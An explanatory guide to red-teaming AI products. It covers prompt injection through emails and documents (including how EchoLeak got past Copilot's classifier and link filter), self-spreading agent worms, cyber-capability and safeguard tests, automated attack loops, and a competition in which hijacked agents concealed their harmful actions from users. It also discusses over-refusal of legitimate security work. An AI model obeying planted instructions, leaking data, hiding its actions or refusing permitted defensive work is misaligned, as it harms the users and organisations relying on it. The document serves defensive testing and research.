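Attackers also use requests to extract private information. A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them, including email addresses and phone numbers, and larger models are more prone to this. Testers have to check that the extracted data is accurate, since a model may attach a real address to the wrong person. Attackers are more successful the more they already know. In experiments cited by Vassilev and colleagues, a few fixed requests recovered over 60% of the standing instructions for some combinations of model and dataset.

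Copying a whole model through queries alone is much harder. Researchers have shown that an exact copy is impossible and that building even an equivalent one generally takes too much computation to be practical. However, researchers who could only query commercial language models recovered previously unknown internal dimensions and a mathematically equivalent form of one layer. Attackers can use such details to plan a stronger attack, so a red team should report them even if they look harmless.

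For training data, the strongest formal protection is *differential privacy*. Suppose D and D′ are two training sets that differ only in one person's record, and M is the training procedure. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is close to zero, the result is almost equally likely with or without the person's record, so an attacker who studies the model can learn very little about whether that record was there. But a small ε usually makes the model less accurate, and organisations often choose large ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census release, which used an ε of 19.61. At that value, the guarantee allows the probabilities of a result with and without the record to differ by a factor of about 330 million. Actual privacy may be far better than this worst case, and testers can measure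 it by inserting *canaries*, invented records that are easy to recognise, and trying to extract them. Differential privacy does not stop someone from copying the model.

Developers have no comparable guarantee against jailbreaks. They train models to refuse and add separate classifiers to detect harmful requests or answers, but attackers can fool the classifiers too, sometimes with the same input that fooled the model. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and said it supports continually monitoring and updating defences. Testers should therefore record the model version, its settings, which defences were on and how many attempts they made.

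### Retrieved content and memory

An outsider without an account can still attack the office assistant by controlling something it reads. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website passes a visitor's text to a database and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models don't yet have an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data.

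The attacker needs only resource control, such as the ability to send an email or edit a shared page. The attacker might want the assistant to waste time on a long task before answering, stop using its search function, hide a particular source, or reveal a private file. In research on systems that look up documents, a single poisoned document produced several of these effects. ATLAS lists tampering with an assistant's memory as a separate technique.

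The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an attacker could have used a single email to extract data remotely, without logging in or needing the victim to click on anything. The attack combined several bypasses, evading a Microsoft classifier meant to catch this type of injection and then getting around a control that removed suspicious links.

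The security company that found EchoLeak reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June, according to Willison (2025). The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak is good evidence that such an attack could work against a major commercial product, but it doesn't show that criminals were using it.

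A red team testing for similar flaws should record separately whether the assistant retrieved the hostile message, whether a filter flagged it, whether the model followed it, and whether any data left the company. Engineers who know which control stopped the attack are less likely to remove it later to make the product faster.

Developers can filter incoming text, mark it as untrusted, or train the model to give instructions from strangers less weight than those from its owner. Each of these makes prompt injection harder, but NIST says that none offers full protection and that designers may want to assume it will sometimes succeed.

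### Tools and permissions

The severity of an injection depends largely on what the assistant can do. An attacker who influences the model through a request or a document can use whatever permissions the assistant already has, without needing those permissions themselves.

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to summarise her new messages, and one of them contains hidden instructions to find the company's payroll and send it to whoever wrote them. If the model mistakenly follows the instructions, the consequences depend on whether the assistant has permission to read the payroll and to send it to that person.

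| Can it read private files? | Can it send email? | What the attacker can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A misleading summary |
| No | Yes | Emails to other people in the employee's name |
| Yes | No | A misleading summary that may include private data, but no email to the attacker |
| Yes | Yes | The payroll arrives in the attacker's inbox |

The model makes the same mistake in every row, so a test that counted only how often it obeyed hostile instructions would score all four assistants the same, even though only one of them emails the payroll to a stranger.

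Limiting an assistant's permissions can do more than improving the model. Suppose the model follows one hostile message in 100, and its developer reduces this to one in 1,000. If each message has an independent chance of working, an attacker who sends 1,000 of them still has a chance of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. If the assistant cannot send anything out, the same 1,000 messages leak nothing, however often the model follows them. This calculation leaves out that attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances, and that the company might notice the first fifty messages and block the sender.

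An assistant that cannot send email may still have other ways of getting data out, which complicates the third row of the table. EchoLeak, for example, was an extended variant of a pattern Willison had seen in a dozen products, in which the model hides private data in the address of a link and the attacker receives it when the user clicks. Willison calls the combination of private data, hostile content and a way out the "lethal trifecta". Testers checking whether the assistant can leak the payroll therefore have to look for every route out of the company, including links, images and web searches as well as the tool labelled "send".

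Security specialists call this approach *least privilege*, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. It was already in use for agents when NIST published its request for information on agent security in January (Federal Register, 2026). Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that least privilege was among the most common requests in the replies, as was a layer of fixed rules that ordinary software enforces whatever the model produces. The replies are requests, so they are not evidence of how well the controls work.

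An employee who wants help answering suppliers will not be satisfied with an assistant that cannot reply to them. One compromise is to let it reply only to people who have written to her, but this does not block the attacker, who has written to her too. Asking her to approve every message is better, as long as she reads them, which becomes less likely when there are sixty a day.

A more promising design divides the work among several models. NIST mentions giving them different permissions and letting a model deal with untrustworthy sources only through well-defined interfaces. In the office assistant, one model without tools could read the supplier's email and fill in a form with an invoice number, an amount and a date. A second model with tools would see only the form. A hostile supplier could still enter a false amount, but the form would have no room for instructions. This design works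 well for invoices, but it works badly when a message doesn't fit a form.

Permissions also do little to prevent the harm in the first row of the table. If the assistant gives the employee a false bank account number in a summary and she pays it, the attacker has succeeded without using any tool. Preventing this kind of harm still requires a more reliable model and a separate check on payments.

The red team should record which permissions were active, what the assistant attempted, what it completed, and whether a person approved it. An attempt that failed for lack of permission is still a finding, because it could succeed if the company later gives the assistant more access.

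Real incidents can help a team decide which of these attempts to try first. MITRE analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a technique that many attacks share should protect a system more than blocking one that appears in a single attack.

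### Other agents

Now suppose the office assistant can ask a second agent, run by the accounts department, to pay invoices. An outsider cannot contact the accounts agent. But if a hostile email causes the assistant to request a payment, the request reaches the accounts agent from a trusted source and may be processed without further checks. Resource control over the assistant thus lets the attacker use the accounts agent's permissions.

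An attack can also spread from one user's assistant to another's. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a malicious email could instruct an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, whose own assistants would then read them. The message would behave like a computer worm, though it would be ordinary text rather than a program. The attacker might want to collect data from each mailbox or to overload the system.

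Testing each agent alone can miss these attacks. The assistant's team may see a harmless internal request, while the accounts team sees an agent correctly following an instruction from an authorised source. A red team therefore needs to follow the request from beginning to end and record which agent first accepted the hostile instruction, what it passed on, and whose permissions the final action used. When testing a self-spreading message, the red team should use only test accounts and also record how many agents the message reached before something stopped it.

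Respondents to NIST's request for information frequently asked for agents to have their own identities and scoped credentials, which are digital keys that work only for a specified purpose. The accounts agent could then confirm that a request came from the office assistant, and the assistant's key might work only for invoices up to $500. Identity checks alone would not stop the attack above, because the request did come from the assistant. The $500 limit would reduce the loss, though an attacker could still request several payments under $500.

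### Ordinary software and the network

An attacker who breaks into the servers that run the office assistant can read the mailbox directly or copy the file of model weights without having to fool the model. The attacker can get in the same way as in any other intrusion, through a stolen password, an exposed service or an unpatched program. Microsoft's red team found an unpatched program in its video-processing application.

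The code that connects the model to other software deserves particular attention. Some products insert a model's output into a web page or run it as a command without human review. If the programmer assumed that the output would always be safe, an attacker who can influence the model can also attack the page or the computer. Copilot's protection against suspicious links was part of this connecting code, and EchoLeak had to get past both it and the classifier.

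Conventional penetration testers already know to record the affected component and its version, the steps to reproduce the attack, and the access it gave them. For an AI product, they should also record whether the attack depended on the model. If it did, someone should repeat the test after the model is replaced, because the change could make the attack easier or harder. MITRE's threat-emulation tool, Caldera, can help with tests that involve both the model and conventional software, since MITRE released plugins in 2023 that add ATLAS techniques to it.

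The main protections are also familiar. A company can install updates promptly, separate the assistant's servers from the rest of its network, and check the model's output as carefully as it would check text from a stranger. An update can remove a particular software flaw completely, which is rarely possible with a weakness in a model. It does not remove flaws that have not yet been found, however, and Copilot still had to read strangers' emails alongside confidential files after the EchoLeak fix. Microsoft's customers received that fix automatically. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines has to install updates itself, so a red team there should also find out how long that usually takes.

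## Testing whether a model can help with or carry out cyberattacks

The maker of the office assistant worries about people attacking it, but the company that trained the underlying model also has to worry about customers using the model to attack others. Testers investigate the risk of such misuse in three ways. In a *capability test*, they give the model a practice target and see how far it gets. In a *safeguard test*, they send harmful requests to the released product and count how many it answers. In an *uplift study*, they compare people who have the model with people who do not.

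| Test | What testers measure | Safeguards during the test | Alarming result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tasks or attack steps the model completes | Off, if the developer agrees | The model breaks in |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests the product answers | On | The product supplies a usable attack |
| Uplift | The difference between people with and without the model | On or off, depending on the attacker imagined | People with the model get much further |

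A model can look dangerous in a capability test and safe in a safeguard test, and both results can be correct. Suppose a model hacks as well as a professional, but the developer's filters stop nearly every customer who tries to use it that way. The developer might reasonably sell access to the model, but should guard the weights closely, because a thief would get the model without the filters. If a weak model answers every harmful request, its safeguards have failed, but a criminal gains little from it.

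Uplift, meaning how much a model helps an attacker, can differ from both how well its safeguards work and what it can do alone. A product's safeguards might fail to block attack instructions that anyone could find with a search engine, which barely helps the attacker. A model that never completes an attack alone might still help a great deal if its user can correct the few steps it gets wrong.

In all three tests, a person wants the attack to happen. They don't measure whether a model would attack something without being told to. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, classes tests of that as propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

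### How testers build a capability test

The simplest capability tests are sets of separate problems that each require one skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 of these "narrow" tasks, in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a program does without its source code, and cryptography. In July 2026 it used 70 of them to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* sorts the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them.

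| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little work in security | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A model that failed within that limit might succeed with more tokens.

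A single average over these 70 tasks would be easy to misread. A model that solved every task at the two lower levels and none above them would score 61%, though it could not do a practitioner's job. Results by level are more useful, but there are only eight expert tasks, so solving one more raises the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

Scores on such tasks also go out of date quickly. Oathout and colleagues cite AISI figures in which models completed 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen since it began testing.

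Each step of an attack depends on the ones before, so solving separate problems doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack. Testers therefore also build *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks containing planted weaknesses. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four subnets, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. This estimate is a much weaker baseline than measured times from several experts on the same range.

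A model gets up to 100 million tokens for a run on this range, 40 times the limit for an attempt at a narrow task. At advertised prices, such a run cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, both closed Anthropic models. AISI put the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the four on the range, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed runs.

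When a model stalls halfway through a range, testers can't tell from its progress alone whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters for forecasting, because a person guiding the model could supply the plan. AISI regards its comparisons on ranges as weaker evidence than those on narrow tasks, because it has far fewer ranges. It also says it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its results probably underestimate them slightly.

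Ranges are easier than most real targets in some ways. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have made sure there is a route to the goal. No security staff are trying to stop the model, and setting off an alarm has no penalty. Testers also have to seal a range off properly, because models have reached real systems during such tests.

### Kimi K3

The assessment of Kimi K3 shows how these tests work together. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights for download by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a few days before the weights were due.

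The evaluators used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed by Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench contains 41 tasks, each based on a flaw discovered since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, so the benchmark does not measure whether the model could have found the flaw itself.

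A model exploits a flaw of this kind in stages. It has to reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and change the program's memory, then control the order in which the program runs its instructions. The last stage is *arbitrary code execution*, where the attacker can run any code on the target. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* says the benchmark grades progress across 16 capabilities along this route. A model can therefore earn a respectable score without completing an attack, as Kimi K3 did.

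| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

The 76.2% average for the unnamed US models comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then, scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the range on average.

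The difference in arbitrary code execution is the most informative of these results. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 could do some of the early work of an attack on a browser but never finished one, while the leading models finished about half. The range result is more worrying because Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that success that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Ten attempts are too few to tell how often it would succeed, since the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

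The evaluators also combined results from different benchmarks into one capability scale, using a method inspired by item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. In general,

odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 10^(d/400),

where d is the difference in points. If the weaker model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance.

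Kimi K3's position on this scale was the most uncertain because it was based only on ExploitBench. The evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. ExploitBench's 41 tasks all involve a single piece of software, so they can't show whether a model that is poor at attacking browsers is better at cryptography or web applications. The evaluators called the whole assessment preliminary.

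The evaluators disabled the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so the table does not show how the versions on public sale, which have those safeguards enabled, would perform. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from developing exploits or attacking the range. A criminal choosing among these products in July would therefore have found the US models more capable than Kimi K3 but also more likely to refuse.

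Shen presented the July results as a reason for Washington to worry less about the rapid rise of Chinese open models, but newer results undercut that reassurance in less than five months. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, the new model performed about as well as Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model completed the hardest range, and Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

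In July, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It now thinks the gap has stayed about the same, while open models have become much more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. The July scores still show how evaluators measured one model, but they are now a poor guide to what open models can do.

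### Testing the safeguards

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can back up refusal training and classifiers by monitoring customers and banning those who misuse the product. If the developer publishes the weights, it can rely on little except refusal training, which people with the weights can often reverse easily. Even an unmodified model may not refuse consistently. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly reverse engineering tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A test that sends each request only once can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

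Scale AI's comparison, published in November 2026 (Oathout et al.), shows how much safeguards differ between models. People wrote all 1,849 prompts, which cover eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for persuading a model to cooperate. Scale sent the prompts to six models in September. A language model judged the answers and recorded a violation when an answer was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

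The leading open-weight model had a violation rate of 44%, or about 814 prompts. Every closed model from the leading developers stayed under 16%, and the two best were each under 1%, or at most 18 prompts. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and they fit AISI's experience that recent open models showed little resistance.

The percentages are less informative. Scale chose the prompts, so 44% is not the probability that this model will help a criminal who asks. Each prompt was a single message, while a real attacker can rephrase, ask follow-up questions or split a job into parts that look harmless. The comparison also left out the coding-agent tests and expert judges that Scale recommends. It is therefore better evidence of which models refuse single requests than of how well any of them would resist a determined attacker.

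Scale also has a commercial interest in concluding that developers need careful red teaming, and it works for leading AI labs, the kind of company that did well in the comparison. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but a buyer should still want to see the same test run by a tester with no commercial stake in the result, preferably on prompts that the developers have never seen.

Scale's scoring method is useful whether or not the comparison is sound. Graders first score the request without seeing the answer, because a harmless answer can make a suspicious request look innocent, and a dangerous answer can do the reverse. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who receives an explanation must still write the code and find a target, while one who receives working code only has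 to find a target.

The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. For example, if a model supplies a working scanner for software flaws, Scale rates the result as critical if the request named a victim, but only as medium if the scanner was for the user's own code. When the user names a victim, even describing a method counts as a failure. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so they count a tool as supplied even if the model provides it in three harmless-looking pieces.

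### The cost of refusing defenders

A developer could get an excellent score on such a test by making its model refuse every question about security, but the model would then be no help to defenders, who use the same tools as attackers. A port scanner, for example, finds the open connections on a network. A hospital's security staff might run one to find and close those connections before a criminal finds them with the same program. Oathout and colleagues say that the people who ask for this kind of help on AI platforms are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders.

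When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter blocks more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 security requests come from attackers, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It stops nine attackers and about 50 legitimate users. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what the attackers wanted. Most people would accept inconveniencing 50 users to keep nine attackers from getting a working attack on a widely used browser, but blocking the same people over an explanation of port scanning would do more harm than good.

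Safeguard tests should also count legitimate requests that the model refuses. Scale does this by writing four versions of a request on the same topic and checking that the model's caution rises with the risk. A model fails if it refuses all four or answers all four.

Oathout and colleagues go further and argue that refusing a developer who asks how a port scanner works protects no one, since attackers will use a more permissive model. This is clearly right for a port scanner but less convincing for difficult attacks, because the permissive model may be less capable. In July, an attacker refused by the leading US models could have used Kimi K3, which completed on average 11.5 fewer steps of the range. Refusals by the best closed models can thus delay attackers by a few months, which AISI sees as time for defenders with access to those models to prepare. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos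 5 on some ranges, so that delay is over for anything Mythos 5 could do on them.

A harder problem is that models cannot check who is asking. A criminal can claim to be a penetration tester, so Scale scores a request on the help sought and ignores the user's stated reason. This blocks an easy lie, but it also means that honest penetration testers gain nothing by explaining their work. Developers can partly avoid the problem by checking customers before giving them access to a stronger model, instead of inferring their intentions from their prompts. This favours established security firms, and students or volunteers who maintain free software may find it harder to qualify.

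### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures what happens when people use a model for real work, which capability and safeguard tests do not. It compares people who have the model with people who have only what NAAIMES calls the "status quo", such as the internet. The strongest design is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign who gets the model. If participants could choose, the more skilled or enthusiastic ones might all choose the model, and the researchers could not separate its effect from that of skill or enthusiasm.

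Suppose researchers recruit 60 computing students and ask each to break into a practice network within a day. Thirty have the internet and the usual free security tools. The other 30 have the same things plus the model. The researchers give both groups the same instructions and target, and those who mark the results do not know which group a student was in. The uplift is

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

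If 12 of 30 students succeed with the model and 6 of 30 succeed without it, the uplift is 40% − 20%, or 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +43 points, so the model might have made no difference. Researchers need more participants to be confident, and people with relevant skills are expensive to recruit for a day or more. The developer may also replace the model before the study ends.

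The result also applies only to people like the participants. Students might benefit from basic explanations, while an experienced criminal might gain more from a model that does tedious work quickly. Some participants in the control group may secretly use another chatbot, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

Scale's name for one of its two scores, "capability uplift", could be confusing because the score is a grader's judgement of how much an answer would help, and no one checks whether a user could finish the job. Reports of real attacks have a different limitation, which is that they lack a control group. Oathout and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. This shows that capable attackers find such tools useful,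 but not how many of those organisations the group would have attacked without AI.

NIST has been working towards guidance on each of these subjects. The second draft of its voluntary guidelines on misuse of powerful models, from January 2025, includes an appendix on cyber misuse. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a later draft for comment until 31 March 2026. That draft covers tests that run without human participants, so it is relevant to benchmarks such as ExploitBench. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that the draft describes automated benchmarks as less effective for evaluations in which people take part, which is a good reason to treat uplift separately.

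NIST published a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) on 24 November 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Until NIST issues a final version, a developer who says its uplift study follows the document is referring to a proposal that may change.

Researchers who study uplift from a new closed model now have to decide whether the control group may use Kimi K3.1 Pro, a capable hacking assistant that anyone can download. Allowing it means the study measures what the new model adds to what is already available, which could be close to zero. A developer deciding whether to release one more model needs this figure. A government deciding how much to spend on defending hospitals needs to know what AI adds compared with having no such models, which could be a large effect and requires a control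 group without access to them. A study that reports uplift without stating what the control group could use is of little help to either.

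## How people and automated tools find attacks

An outsider could word a hostile email to the office assistant in more ways than any red team could try, so testers have to search for wordings that work. What they find depends on both how they search and how secure the assistant is. They can ask experts to attack it by hand, run software that generates and improves attacks, or invite the public to compete for prizes.

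| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | Unfamiliar flaws, and attacks that combine the model with ordinary software | Anything they lack the time or the idea to try | Skilled people's time |
| Automated attackers | Variations on known types of attack, and old flaws that return after an update | Failures that nobody told the software to look for | Computing, and building a judge that works |
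| Public competitions | Tricks that only one person in several hundred would think of | Anything outside the organisers' scenarios | Prizes, hosting and judging |

### Expert testers

An expert can change the aim of a test halfway through. Suppose the assistant refuses to email the payroll to a stranger but does something odd with a link in its reply. An expert may realise that the link could be another way to get data out, and switch to investigating it. A program that only counts emails sent to strangers would record a failed attack.

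People also have to decide what counts as a failure. At DEF CON in 2024, participants attacked a single model and had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output. They used Inspect, a free testing framework from AISI, but according to CSET, human judges still worked nonstop through the weekend to evaluate the reports.

Experts are scarce and manual testing is slow, so a company that changes its assistant every week can't hire a red team to test each version. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual testing as costly, inconsistent and hard to repeat often, although it gives no figures.

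### The automated loop

Srivastava and colleagues describe automated red teaming as an interaction between an attack model, a target and a judge. To test the office assistant, the team gives the attack model a goal, such as obtaining a fake payroll file, and the attack model writes a hostile email. The assistant reads the email in a test mailbox and responds. The judge, which may be another model or a simple program, scores the response. The attack model uses the score, and often the response, to write the next email. This repeats until an attack works or the budget runs out.

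The judge's score has to be detailed enough to guide the search. If it records only success or failure, the attack model has no way to identify which failed attempt came closest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by having a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 and by showing the attack model what the target had done.

There are several ways to improve the next attempt. *Gradient-based* methods need access to the target's weights to calculate which changes to the text should help most. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable for language models. *Reinforcement learning* trains the attack model to produce more of the kind of text that scored well. *Search* methods keep a pool of the best attempts and prompt the attack model for variations on them, without retraining it. The review also covers attacks that take several turns of conversation,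 attacks that split a request between text and an image, and attackers that are agents with tools and memory.

Two free tools let an ordinary security team do much of this. One, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, is at version 0.18.0 and has more than 190 probes, which test for particular weaknesses. Its vocabulary is confusing because a "generator" is the connection to the target, while the probes propose the attempts and "detectors" act as the judge. By default, garak collects five responses to each prompt. Some probes use a fixed list of prompts and go through the loop only once, while others adapt to the responses.

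With Microsoft's PyRIT, testers script the loop themselves. The maker of the office assistant might run garak after every update as a broad check, and use PyRIT when its testers want to try a particular attack. Neither tool can determine which failures would matter to the company. CSET made this point about automation frameworks in general, and added that they cover only certain kinds of input.

### Where the loop breaks

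Automated attackers often lack variety. When reinforcement learning rewards an attack model for one successful trick, the model tends to keep producing similar attacks, and engineers may receive a hundred reports of the same flaw. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) lists low diversity as a limitation of this approach. Nasr and colleagues used a search method that tried many formats, languages and disguises, but they noticed no completely new strategies.

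The attack model may also learn to fool the judge instead of the target. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attack model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which was no evidence of whether the defence worked. They therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. Srivastava and colleagues cite research finding that a change of style alone can mislead a judge, so a high success rate may be due more to the judge's errors than to weaknesses in the target.

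Developers build and test safeguards mainly in English, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that attacks in other languages, or in a mixture of languages, are more likely to get past them. For one Chinese benchmark they describe, software expanded 540 harmful requests into 10,800 attacks, which exposed weaknesses that English tests had missed. A loop in which the attack model, the target and the judge all work best in English would probably miss these weaknesses too.

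The review is a better guide to the range of methods than to how common or effective each one is. Its search left out the preprint server where, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge, most of the articles first appear. The search was also so broad that a paper could qualify by having the word "automated" in its abstract, and the results included well-known image datasets for training computers to recognise handwriting and objects.

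### Why known attacks give a flattering result

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a saved collection of attacks against it. But developers can train their models on the same collection, and a real attacker whose first attack fails will try a different one. If no attack in the collection succeeds, that shows only that the defence stopped those particular attacks.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much difference this makes. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The table shows some of their results for agents that read hostile content. PIGuard is a filter that tries to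 recognise malicious text, MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions, and MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections.

| System | Success of known attacks | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% |
| MetaSecAlign, no added defence | 5% | 96% |

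GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example. The known attacks never worked on it, so a buyer who saw only that test would think it immune. The adaptive search succeeded against it in three-quarters of the scenarios, and half of those successes took at most 58 attempts.

One objection is that these attackers had unrealistic advantages. They could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, and when they faced a filter, they could see its score for how likely the text was to be malicious. Someone emailing the office assistant wouldn't see that score, and usually wouldn't see the assistant's actions either. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. This is convincing for a defence on public sale, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it, but less so for a private system that blocks senders after a few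 suspicious messages.

The study also doesn't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading anything from outsiders, because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the scenarios. Such an agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, which rules out much of an office assistant's job. Filters also make agents less useful. With PIGuard switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

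AI companies' disclosures can mix the two kinds of test. VentureBeat compared OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, where 1 is perfect, with a 31.5% attack success rate that Anthropic reported for a browser agent. OpenAI had used known attacks, while Anthropic had used an attacker that adapted as it went, so comparing the two results reveals very little about which company's product is safer.

### People against automated search

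Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared people with their automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

People's clear lead over the search depends on counting several hundred of them as one attacker. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The search also had only one run at each scenario and might have done better with several. The crowd's advantage seems to have come at least as much from the number of people with different ideas as from the typical participant's skill.

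### The Gray Swan competition

The largest published test of this kind on agent hijacking comes from Gray Swan, a security company that hosts public attack competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition, in which participants won money for making AI agents break their rules. According to Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security*, they succeeded in about one in every 25 chats.

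The later competition focused on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts, and at least once against every model. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

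In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. For example, an agent asked to find urgent emails might instead mark a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to hide what had happened from the user. A program checked the action and a language model judged the reply.

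These are the rates for five of the models, including the most and least vulnerable.

| Model | Attack success rate | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 |

Competition participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that successes continued at a roughly constant rate, and participants had not run out of attacks when the organisers ended the competition.

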